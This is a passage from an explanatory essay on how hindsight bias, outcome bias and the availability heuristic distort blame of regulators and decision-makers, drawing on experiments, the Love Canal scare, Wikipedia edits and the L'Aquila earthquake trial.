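Outcome bias could explain this, since Baron and Hershey's students rated a decision lower when it ended badly, even though they knew the odds. A juror might condemn the city because the flood makes the risk look higher (hindsight bias) or because it makes the decision look worse at any level of risk (outcome bias). *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* adds that outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. Courts need to know how much each bias contributes, because expert testimony about the risk can correct hindsight bias but has no obvious effect on outcome bias.

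Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), tried to separate the two in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In the main story, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her fruit pickers beside a river that has flooded before. She decides there will be no flood this year and spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, a downpour floods the lodgings, and a worker and his two children die. People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had had less reason to expect a dry year. They also rated her as more negligent (d = 0.61) and more to blame (d = 0.70), although they had read that the flood came from a downpour "that nobody saw coming".

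Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It suggested that nearly all of the extra blame came from people's views of what Ms Russel had reason to expect and of her negligence. About two thirds of the extra punishment, however, came directly from the deaths, whatever people thought of the risk.

A mediation analysis can easily reverse cause and effect. Somebody who is angry about the dead children might blame Ms Russel first, then raise their own estimate of the risk to justify the blame. Strohmaier and colleagues suspected something like this among their insolvency specialists. They found that the bankruptcy lowered ratings of the plan more among specialists who believed strongly in free will, a belief that tends to go with a desire to punish.

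A better test is to fix the probability and see whether the extra blame disappears. In another experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń added an expert witness who testified that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%. The difference in perceived negligence fell to a d of 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in blame fell only from 0.70 to 0.38. When they repeated the test with a story about a speeding driver, the difference in blame fell from 0.52 to 0.40. These figures suggest that perceived probability explains between about a quarter and a half of the extra blame, far less than the mediation analysis indicated. The true share may be higher, because more than half of the people who heard the flood expert still put the chance above 5%.

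Most people don't seem to think that outcomes should affect judgements of negligence. When 84 people read both versions of the farm story side by side, about 80% rated the lucky and the unlucky farmer as equally negligent, and a smaller majority blamed them equally. Only 49% gave them equal punishment. Nobes (2023) reports that people usually punish an accident severely only if they think the person was negligent and the result was bad. An official may therefore lose her job after a disaster for a lapse that would have led to a reprimand if no disaster had followed, even if everyone judges the lapse itself correctly.

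Kneer and Skoczeń tried two other remedies. People who estimated the risk before they learned the ending were slightly less biased afterwards, but not significantly so in statistical terms. Reading two possible endings before learning which one had happened worked better, cutting the effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48. The judge in the Duluth trial had only told jurors to imagine other endings, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the jurors may not have made the effort.

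### How the law limits hindsight

Rachlinski argued in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998) that courts already have several ways to limit the effects of hindsight bias. One is to rely on standards set beforehand. In a malpractice case, for example, an American court usually asks whether the doctor followed the customary practice of the profession. The jury can then compare what the doctor did with what other doctors were doing at the time, without having to estimate the probability of harm.

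The weakness of this approach is that the standard may be too low. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand himself held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them. Fixed standards also do little to protect regulators, because regulators write many of them. If a plant explodes even though its owner followed every rule, the owner can point to the rules, and people will ask why the regulator did not write stricter ones. There is often no earlier standard for judging whether the regulator should have done so.

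Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence also bars plaintiffs from proving negligence with evidence of safety measures that the defendant took after the accident. They can use that evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a measure was feasible. Guthrie explains that the rule is meant to encourage repairs. It also keeps jurors from seeing a cheap fix that would make the earlier omission look inexcusable.

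The exclusion works best if the person deciding the case never hears of the repair. Guthrie describes an experiment in which Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave Ohio judges the case of a man burned while pouring petrol from a can. None of the judges who read only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable. Other judges also read that the manufacturer had later sent a warning and recall letter, on the orders of a federal safety board, and that the court had excluded the letter as evidence. Of these judges, 25% held the manufacturer liable. Public inquiries usually have no such rule, so if a regulator tightens its rules after a disaster, critics can quote the change against it.

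A third device is deference. The business judgement rule in American law limits the liability of company directors for decisions that turned out badly. Rachlinski quotes a court's view that "after the fact litigation is a most imperfect device" for judging such decisions. The Federal Tort Claims Act similarly protects US federal agencies by barring suits over officials' discretionary choices. But deference can also protect directors and officials whose decisions were bad from the start.

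Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a more radical proposal, to split the trial so that the jury decides on negligence before it learns the outcome. They doubt that this could work fully, because jurors would guess that there had been an accident. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think it is impossible in Germany, where a negligence offence requires that the defendant caused a foreseeable harm, so the court has to know what the harm was. They suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had, except in cases so famous that every expert already knows the outcome.

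All of these devices can also keep useful evidence from the court. Like Baron and Hershey, Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision. If a factory fixes a machine for $50 the day after it cuts off someone's hand, the repair is evidence that B was small. Excluding such evidence makes the most sense when the parties can prove the cost and the earlier risk another way.

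### Strict liability

The law can also avoid the question of foreseeability through strict liability, under which whoever causes a certain kind of harm pays for it, however careful they were. The court has to establish that the defendant caused the harm and how much damage it did, but not how likely the accident looked beforehand, so hindsight bias has much less influence on its decision.

Strict liability should also lead to better decisions than a negligence rule applied by biased courts. Suppose Duluth's operator could prevent only some floods, cutting the yearly risk from 20% to 12%. Hiring him would then save $80,000 a year on average but cost $100,000, so it would not be worth the money. The table shows what the city could expect to pay each year under three kinds of court.

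| | City hires the operator | City does not hire him |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence rule, accurate court | $100,000 | $0 |
| Negligence rule, court that wrongly thinks the operator was required | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | $220,000 | $200,000 |

A city that expects the court to be biased will hire the operator, because hiring him protects it from every lawsuit, including those over floods he could not have stopped. Under strict liability, hiring him offers no such protection, so the city has reason to do so only if he prevents more damage than he costs.

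In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou (2025) find the same kind of overcaution in a mathematical model of auditors, who check companies' accounts. Auditors who expect biased judges will probably put in more effort than is worthwhile. Capping their liability, or holding them liable only for gross negligence, generally does not solve the problem, and training the judges may backfire.

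Strict liability has drawbacks too. The city pays $1 million after a flood even if its decision was sensible, and careful people may give up useful activities because they cannot afford the occasional accident. It also works badly if the damage is far more than the defendant can pay.

Liability for every accident suits regulators particularly badly. A chemical company that pays for its explosions also keeps its profits, so it has a reason to weigh the cost of explosions against those profits. A regulator that had to pay for every explosion at the plants it licensed would get none of the profits, and its easiest way to save money would be to stop issuing licences.

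Strict liability also cannot settle whether an official did anything wrong. Kneer and Skoczeń note that Western criminal law has a "deep distaste for strict liability", and most people would feel the same about dismissing an inspector for an accident she could not have expected. A prosecutor, or a minister deciding whether to dismiss her, still has to ask what the inspector could have foreseen.

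## Love Canal and the effect of news coverage

Most people who blame a regulator know about the disaster from the news, rather than from sitting through a trial or reading an inquiry's files. The news covers some dangers far more than others, which could distort people's judgement through the availability heuristic, because a danger that is often in the news comes to mind easily and may therefore seem common.

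### Ease of recall and judged frequency

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested the heuristic by playing people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write down the names afterward, remembered about 65% of the famous ones and 42% of the rest.

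In a better-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. This is weaker evidence, because only eight consonants are more common in third place in the word count they used, so a person who always answers "first" will be right about most consonants.

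*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) applied the idea to 41 causes of death in the United States. The researchers told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the annual deaths from the other causes. People overestimated most rare causes and underestimated most common ones, so the fairest comparisons are between causes that kill similar numbers. The researchers also counted the deaths reported in a newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, over 184 days.

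| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |

Tornadoes killed slightly fewer people than lightning, but participants thought tornadoes killed about five times as many. After Lichtenstein and colleagues adjusted for the general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted the remaining errors better than any of the seven other measures they tried. Warning people about the effects of publicity and memorable deaths did not help. In one test, where people tried to improve on an earlier group's wrong answer, those who had read the warning got closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who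 had not.

The most quoted part of this work has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for later studies that measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes of death. He found two, one from Germany (45 people) and one from Switzerland (85 people), and he had worked on both. In Germany, Switzerland and the United States, the media gave dramatic deaths far more than their share of attention. But only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. When Pachur pooled the three studies, the data were about seven times more probable if there was no such difference than if there was one. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among their family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than they followed media coverage.

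People therefore seem able to discount the news when they have better information. They rarely have it for industrial disasters, since hardly anyone knows a victim of a nuclear accident, so a list made up mostly of diseases and everyday accidents is a poor test of how news affects people in such cases. Coverage may also frighten people without changing their estimates of the risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water and asked people what they would pay to remove it. People offered the same amount even when the risk was ten times higher.

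### Love Canal, 1976 to 1980

Love Canal was an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the city's Board of Education for $1. The site became a school and a playground, surrounded by more than 200 houses. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses the public reaction that followed as its main example of a costly scare over a small risk.

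The canal overflowed in 1976 after several years of heavy rain and snow. That year, a commission monitoring the Great Lakes found the insecticide Mirex in fish from Lake Ontario, and state officials identified Love Canal as a major source. Local newspapers began to report on burned children, black sludge and sickening smells. At first, neither state nor federal officials tried to reassure the residents. Kuran and Sunstein think the officials probably feared that reassurance would only breed distrust, and expected the worry to fade. The officials ordered tests, which found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the results but reported that the levels were not threatening and that the water was safe to drink.

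In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife in the neighbourhood, read the stories in the *Niagara Falls Gazette* and started taking a petition door to door. In early August the state's health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared a public health emergency. He called the site a "great and imminent peril", told residents to stay out of their basements and not to eat from their gardens, and asked pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. President Carter declared a federal emergency on 7 August. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move the 239 families nearest the canal at the state's expense.

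Within days, scientists who re-examined the evidence began to signal that officials had overstated the danger, and Carey toned down his statements. But in early 1979 Congress heard about new studies that reported very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease. Other scientists thoroughly discredited these studies two years later. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study for the Justice Department that had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. No outside scientist had yet reviewed the study, and it too turned out to be flawed. Carey's review panel endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but this had no noticeable effect on what followed. Also in May, a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

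Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. EPA staff had been working on such a law before the publicity began, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

### How a cascade works

Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which repeated public discussion makes a risk seem more and more plausible. It usually starts with a striking event and combines two mechanisms.

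In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger rely on what others seem to believe. Suppose that each resident has one piece of private evidence, such as a test of her own basement, which points the right way two times in three, and that danger and safety look equally likely at the start. The first two residents get bad tests and say that the site is dangerous. The third gets a clean test. For her, the odds of danger are

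2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1,

so she sensibly sides with her neighbours. A fourth resident with a clean test is in the same position, because he knows that the third would have joined in whatever her test showed. A hundred worried residents may therefore have only two residents' worth of evidence behind them. If the site is really safe, there is still a one in nine chance that the first two tests will both be bad. Everyone in this example reasons correctly, and Kuran and Sunstein agree that joining an informational cascade can be perfectly rational.

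In a reputational cascade, people say what will earn them approval, whatever they privately think. By 1979, people who questioned the usual account of Love Canal risked accusations of taking part in a cover-up. Officials feel this pressure too. After TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, there were signs that the officials in charge did not believe terrorists had caused the crash. According to Kuran and Sunstein, they pretended to take the idea seriously because dismissing it would have seemed callous. The government soon adopted security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year.

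The two mechanisms strengthen each other. A resident who thinks her neighbours are overreacting can at first find others who agree and read sceptical editorials. As other sceptics fall silent, she hears fewer doubts and starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. If she then joins her neighbours or stops voicing her doubts, the remaining sceptics hear from one fewer person who agrees with them.

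Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start or sustain a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and Gibbs was the leading one at Love Canal. To hold reporters' attention, her group once took two coffins, one of them child-sized, to the state capital. She also urged residents to report every possible symptom to doctors and officials, even two extra pimples. Advice like this would raise the number of reported illnesses even in a healthy neighbourhood.

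A clearer case of a planned campaign is the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. It set out to repeat this message through so many outlets that ordinary consumers could not avoid hearing it. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. By the time it announced the lower risk, demand for apples had collapsed, and growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million. (Some scientists still defended the original warning in the 1990s.)

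Neither case requires bad faith. Kuran and Sunstein think that most availability entrepreneurs more or less believe what they say, partly because their friends believe it too. They also accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to serious problems that people have ignored.

### Were the residents right to be alarmed?

Gibbs drew the opposite lesson from Love Canal, that a government protects people from poisoning only when they force it to. The basic facts partly support her. A company had buried thousands of tons of chemicals next to people's homes, the school stood on the dump, and tests had found carcinogens in nearby basements. The local health department cited studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, but it didn't explain to residents what the figures meant.

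Kuran and Sunstein reply that nobody has proved the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They cite follow-up studies by the New York State Department of Health that found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 soil, air and groundwater samples that found "no evidence of environmental contamination". The EPA finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests of basements, which they also report. Their summary of the health research comes from a booklet on the "greatest unfounded health scares" of recent times, a source unlikely to present evidence on the residents' side. In research published after 1999, the state health department found no overall excess of cancer among former residents, but found more premature births than expected in the area before the evacuations.

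However, these studies cannot show whether the residents were right to be alarmed in 1978, just as the flood cannot show whether Duluth was negligent. People who know that researchers later found little harm tend to think the danger was obviously small, which is hindsight bias in favour of the officials. The residents had to judge by what they knew in August 1978, when the state's health commissioner had told them to stay out of their basements. He thought the site too dangerous for children under two, so the parents of a three-year-old had good reason to worry. Most of the families also moved away, so later studies cannot show how healthy they would have been if they had stayed.

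The second evacuation is harder to defend. Relocating the 700 families cost at least $3 million, and Carey obtained another $15 million in federal money towards new homes. That comes to roughly $26,000 a family. If we count a serious illness as a $1 million loss, then by the Hand formula moving a family is worthwhile only if staying carries a risk of such illness above about 2.6%. By then, Carey's panel had looked at the studies suggesting serious harm and endorsed none of them.

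Superfund raises a different question, because it committed billions of dollars to waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein point out that smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and argue that campaigns for better diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less money. This is a strong argument about priorities, but it does not show that Congress would have spent the money on diet without Superfund. A resident could be right to want to leave her house even if the programme her protest helped create was poor value.

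### The next disaster and the last one

Availability and hindsight bias are easy to confuse because both make a disaster seem more likely than it was. Availability makes people overestimate the chance of another disaster, while hindsight bias makes them overestimate how predictable the last one was. Politicians who promised to prevent "more Love Canals" were talking about future risk, whereas people who say the Board of Education should have known better than to accept a chemical dump for $1 are judging a decision from the 1950s. Whether that criticism is right depends on what Hooker told the board and what people then knew about buried chemicals.

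The two errors also need different corrections. A person who overestimates the chance of another explosion should look at how many plants explode each year. If she overestimates how predictable the last explosion was, she also needs the regulator's records from before it happened. She can make either mistake without the other. After a freak accident, she may accept that nobody could have foreseen it and still be terrified of the next one. Or she may think the regulator missed an obvious warning, but that another accident is unlikely now that everyone is paying attention.

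News coverage can easily produce both errors at once. A television documentary about a plant explosion might open with an engineer's memo about a corroded valve, cut to the fire, and return to the memo at the end. The fire makes explosions easy to imagine, and the memo makes this one look predictable. Other engineers may have written hundreds of similar memos about plants that never exploded, but the producer leaves them out because they don't make a good story. The documentary contains nothing false, but its viewers see only the warning that came true.

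### Hindsight in Wikipedia articles

Researchers can observe this kind of selection on Wikipedia because it stores every earlier version of an article. Aileen Oeberst, who had tested the German judges, worked with Ina von der Beck and others to compare versions written before and after various events. Their 2018 study appears in von der Beck's dissertation. Most of the articles showed no hindsight bias, but those about disasters did. Eight weeks after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, the article on the plant strongly suggested that a disaster had been likely, which the version from just before the accident had not. The main reason was that editors had added facts that were known before the accident but that nobody had thought worth including, such as the risks of that type of reactor.

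An editor can follow Wikipedia's rules, which require verifiable facts and a neutral tone, and still choose only the facts that point towards the accident. The rules therefore offer little protection against hindsight bias.

*I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) reports an experiment on whether the bias comes from the writers. In it, 176 people wrote an encyclopedia article about an imaginary dam in Spain. All worked from the same eleven short newspaper items, but only some learned that the dam had collapsed. Three raters, who did not know which writers had learned this, scored how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable, on a scale from 1 to 5. Articles by people who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49, which is still below the middle of the scale, and the others averaged 1.92, a fairly large difference (d ≈ 0.75). Whether people wrote alone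 or together made no significant difference.

Von der Beck and her colleagues then tested the effect on readers, using the Wikipedia article about an accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia. None of the 135 participants had known about the accident. Some were told only that it had happened, and others also read the article. Those who read the article thought the accident more inevitable (d = 0.62). They also thought it slightly more likely and more foreseeable, but these differences were not statistically significant.

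The results for Fukushima were different. One study included 446 people from six countries, all of whom could already have known about the accident. Those who read the later version of the article rated the accident 1.21 points more likely on an 11-point scale than those who read the earlier version. They also rated it 0.27 points more foreseeable on a 5-point scale, but no more inevitable. When von der Beck and her colleagues repeated the study with 59 Americans and 85 Vietnamese, the Americans rated the accident's foreseeability 2.69 on average after reading the earlier version and 3.54 after reading the later one. The Vietnamese ratings hardly differed between versions.

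An article about a disaster can therefore make readers think the disaster was more predictable, but it is much less certain which of their judgements change, and in which countries. Some of the change may also be reasonable. If a reader learns that engineers already knew about the reactor's risks, that is relevant to what the regulator could have foreseen. Her mistake would be to treat the facts in the article as a fair sample of the information the regulator had. Wikipedia is not a particularly bad source in this respect. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress, 2020) found the bias in individual people but not in the Wikipedia articles it examined.

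None of these experiments asked readers whom they blamed, so they do not show directly that coverage makes people blame regulators more. Coverage could plausibly have this effect, because reading a biased article sometimes makes a disaster seem more foreseeable, and in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments people blamed the farmer more partly because the flood seemed more probable to them. But the effect could be small, because biased articles do not reliably make disasters seem more foreseeable, and perceived probability explains only part of the blame.

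Researchers could easily test the effect of news coverage on blame directly. They would give three groups the same file on what a regulator knew. The first group would read only the file, the second would also read news reports that quote only the warning that came true, and the third would read those reports with a count of the warnings that did not come true. Everyone would then rate how much the regulator was to blame. If the third group blamed the regulator less than the second, journalists could make their coverage fairer simply by including the count, at least in cases where someone has kept one.

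## The L'Aquila earthquake trial

In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila, in central Italy, convicted six scientists and one official of manslaughter over an earthquake. The prosecutors had not accused them of failing to predict it, but many news reports described their crime that way. Mackinnon (2014), in *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*, wrote that the seven had "faced jail for failing to predict a deadly 2009 earthquake". Convicting them for that would have been a very clear case of hindsight bias, because nobody can predict earthquakes.

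### The tremors and the reassurances

Small earthquakes began in the area in December 2008. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, a legal commentary on the case, counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. One of the strongest, of magnitude 4.1, came on 30 March. Seismologists use the term "swarm" for a cluster like this, in which no single earthquake stands out.

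Meanwhile, a local laboratory technician called Gioacchino Giuliani was predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon gas. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, but the media reported them widely and some people left their towns. On 30 March the regional civil protection office told the press that it expected no more shocks.

Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's national Civil Protection Department, invited members of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on disasters, to a meeting in L'Aquila the next day. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes an earlier wiretap in which Bertolaso told a local official that the meeting would be "more of a media operation". He wanted the experts to say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy and prevented a damaging earthquake.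 This is wrong because a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much energy as nearly 3,000 magnitude 4 tremors, and a swarm makes a large earthquake more likely in the short term.

The scientists were more careful. They concluded that a series of small shocks was not a sure sign that a strong one would follow. They thought a repeat of the great earthquake of 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but they could not rule it out.

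Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, was not a seismologist. He told a television interviewer that, according to the scientific community, "there is no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Crispi and Jordan both say he made this claim before the meeting, but AGI (2016), an Italian news agency, places the interview after it. At the press conference after the meeting, he did not correct himself and added that he expected no shocks stronger than those so far.

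On the night of 5 April, two more shocks hit the city, at 22:48 and 00:39. People in L'Aquila traditionally left their homes after a strong shock, in case a worse one followed. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, discussed with his wife and their terrified nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside. He remembered the official statements that each shock made a large earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay in. At 3:32 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building and killed his wife and daughter. The earthquake killed 309 people in all.

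### How likely a large earthquake was

After the disaster, the Italian government asked ten scientists from nine countries to report on what seismologists can know in advance. Their report as the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting is Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. They distinguish a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability. They found no reliable way to make short-term predictions of large earthquakes, but forecasts are possible because earthquakes cluster. (Bertolaso appointed this commission, and one member worked at an institute whose president was later a defendant. However, its estimates come from published statistical models.)

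Two regularities are enough for a rough forecast. An earthquake has about a 10% chance of triggering a larger one, and earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. On the local scale that gave 4.1 for the shock of 30 March, the later disaster measured 5.9. The chance that the first would lead to one at least as large as the second was therefore about

0.10 × 10^−(5.9 − 4.1) ≈ 0.0016,

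or 1 in 630.

More careful models produce similar estimates. One treats every earthquake as a possible trigger for others. Jordan and colleagues report that this model's estimate of the risk for the day before the disaster was 5 to 25 times the long-term average across some 3,600 square kilometres. In the 100 square kilometres where the tremors clustered, the risk was about 100 times the average, but the chance of a large earthquake that day was still far below 1%. Another method, which California has used for two decades, is based on how often smaller shocks precede large earthquakes. Its estimate is about 0.8% over three days, eight to ten times as high as the first model's. The true risk over three days was therefore probably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 125.

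Of the 26 major earthquakes in Italy over 60 years, six (23%) struck within three days after a moderate shock nearby. This figure is easy to confuse with the chance that a moderate shock would be followed by a major earthquake, which was under 1%. Jordan estimates that raising an alarm was over 100 times more likely to be wrong than not raising one.

Evacuating the city would have been hard to justify. The earthquake killed about one person for every 200 it displaced, so a 0.8% chance of it gave someone who stayed at home for three days very roughly a 1 in 25,000 risk of dying. If we value a life at €1 million, avoiding that risk was worth about €40 per person. This is far too little to pay for an evacuation, but it could justify spending a night in the car, especially for someone in a weak building. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010), a proper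 cost-benefit analysis, also found that evacuation is rarely worth the cost, and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

Some seismologists think the warning was stronger. Gulia et al. (2016) calculated that a change in the ratio of small to large tremors before the disaster raised the probability a further fiftyfold, enough to justify a short evacuation. Papadopoulos, Charalampakis and colleagues (2010) titled their analysis *Strong foreshock signal preceding the L'Aquila (Italy) earthquake*. But both teams already knew when and where the earthquake had struck. Their results would be much better evidence against the commission if somebody had applied the same methods beforehand to many swarms, including those that did not lead to a large earthquake.

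A 2004 hazard map had marked the area as one of the most dangerous in Italy for earthquakes. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila non era imprevedibile* reports that a judge in a separate trial called the earthquake foreseeable because large ones recur there about every 325 years. That rate implies a chance of about 14% over 50 years, high enough that engineers should have designed houses to withstand one. Over the six days between the meeting and the disaster, the same rate implies a chance of only 0.005%, which gave families no particular reason to expect an earthquake when deciding where to sleep that week.

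### The charge

When prosecutors indicted the seven in June 2010, scientific societies around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. Psychologists later used the case as an example of hindsight bias. In *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016) write that the court sentenced the group for failing to warn the public of the earthquake, and that the court probably thought they "should have known" more than they did. Their account leaves out the 2014 acquittals.

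The actual charge, which Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012), the first judgment, reproduces in full, was different. The prosecutors accused the seven of a superficial and ineffective assessment of the risk, and of giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. They argued that this had led people to stay indoors, and named 37 who died and five who were injured. (News reports usually put the deaths at issue in the trial at 29.)

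The judge, Marco Billi, agreed that no one could have predicted the earthquake, according to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013). UPI (2013) quotes him as writing that "'Science' is not being put on trial" for failing to predict it. He sentenced each of the seven defendants to six years in prison.

So the common reading is wrong about the charge. But Billi could still have been biased by hindsight if he judged the risk assessment to be poor because the earthquake followed it.

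### Hindsight in the first judgment

One test of the criticisms is whether they would still be fair if the swarm had died out in April 2009.

The criticism of De Bernardinis does not depend on hindsight. His claim that the tremors reduced the danger by discharging energy was bad science on the day he made it, and any seismologist could have told him so. Criticism of the "media operation" does not depend on hindsight either, because Bertolaso described his plan before the meeting started.

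The criticism of the scientists' analysis is also partly valid. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* reports that one of the defendants, Enzo Boschi, called it superficial. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, a study of the trial documents, adds that the assessment was purely technical, with little attention to the social conditions that put local people at risk. A better approach was available. Physics World's *How to forecast an earthquake* describes how, in the same month, experts in California estimated a 1–5% chance of a large earthquake after a swarm there and issued an alert. No large earthquake followed, but the alert was still reasonable.

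However, a superficial analysis can reach the right answer. To show that this one had failed the public, Billi needed to establish what a thorough analysis would have found. Crispi points out that Billi appointed no independent experts to determine this. A thorough analysis might well have produced a probability below 1%, which is compatible with "unlikely, but we cannot rule it out".

Billi also criticised the scientists for ignoring a 1995 paper that, according to Science Chronicle (2016), forecast with certainty that a major earthquake would strike L'Aquila by 2015. This criticism looks like hindsight, because the paper stands out for a forecast that came true. Even if the scientists had fully believed it, an earthquake that is certain to happen at an unknown time in the next six years or so has only about a 0.3% chance of happening in any given week.

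The legal basis of the conviction had a similar flaw. Billi relied on a 1992 law that requires the civil protection service to forecast and prevent disasters but does not specify how. After a disaster, it is easy to say that someone broke a rule like that. The appeal court objected that Billi had searched after the fact for a precaution to fit that particular earthquake.

Finally, Billi had to decide whether the reassurances had caused the deaths. He could legitimately consider the outcome here, since manslaughter requires a death. But much of the evidence came from relatives and friends, who testified more than two years later about why the victims had stayed indoors. They may have been right, but grief and knowledge of the outcome could easily have made an official's words seem more decisive than they were on the night of the earthquake.

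### Why the appeal court separated the official from the scientists

In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Billi had treated the seven as a group with shared knowledge and responsibility. The appeal judges decided that the meeting had not been an official session of the commission, so they assessed what each man had said separately.

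They found no evidence that the science of the time supported a different assessment from the one the scientists gave. They also found that the civil protection authorities were responsible for informing the public, and that the invitation to the meeting had not mentioned this task. One of the scientists had given television interviews, but he had said only that nobody could predict earthquakes, and no witness gave his words as a reason for staying indoors.

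De Bernardinis had given a scientific opinion without being an expert and without waiting to hear from the experts. The judges thought he should have realised that people who heard it might give up their usual precautions. They relied on ordinary experience of how people respond to official advice, and checked whether each victim had normally gone outside after a shock and had stopped doing so after hearing him.

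On 31 March, nobody could tell whether a large earthquake was coming, but the statement "there is no danger" was false. It would have been false even if the tremors had stopped the next day. A statement about risk can be wrong when someone makes it, even if the event is unforeseeable. A reviewer can check such a statement against what experts knew at the time, without asking whether anyone should have seen the disaster coming.

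Jordan thinks the authorities made this error because Giuliani's predictions had reduced the discussion to a yes-or-no question. They wanted to calm people, so they seemed to answer "no", which Jordan calls an "anti-alarm". He regrets that they did not tell people that the risk had risen or advise them how to prepare, but he sees no merit in prosecuting public servants who acted in good faith.

Crispi objects to the remaining conviction on different grounds. He argues that Italian law requires De Bernardinis to have been able to foresee the deaths, not only that people would feel reassured, and the judges had accepted that nobody can predict earthquakes. The judges replied that De Bernardinis could not have ruled out a strong shock, but Crispi thinks this would make every event that nobody can rule out foreseeable.

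This is a serious objection to a manslaughter conviction, but a weaker one to blaming De Bernardinis at all. Under the Hand formula, even a small risk can require a precaution if the precaution costs less than the expected loss. If his words would lead to ten deaths in a large earthquake, and each life is valued at €1 million, a 0.8% chance of such an earthquake makes the expected loss €80,000. The precaution was to say that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible. If this warning had sent tens of thousands of people outdoors for a night, the disruption could have cost more than €80,000. But residents could have weighed a cold night against a small risk for themselves, and he made that harder by telling them there was no risk.

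In November 2015, Italy's highest court upheld the six acquittals and the conviction of De Bernardinis, whose sentence was suspended. Vittorini said the conviction proved the state had been wrong at L'Aquila, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Cassazione conferma assoluzioni esperti*. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

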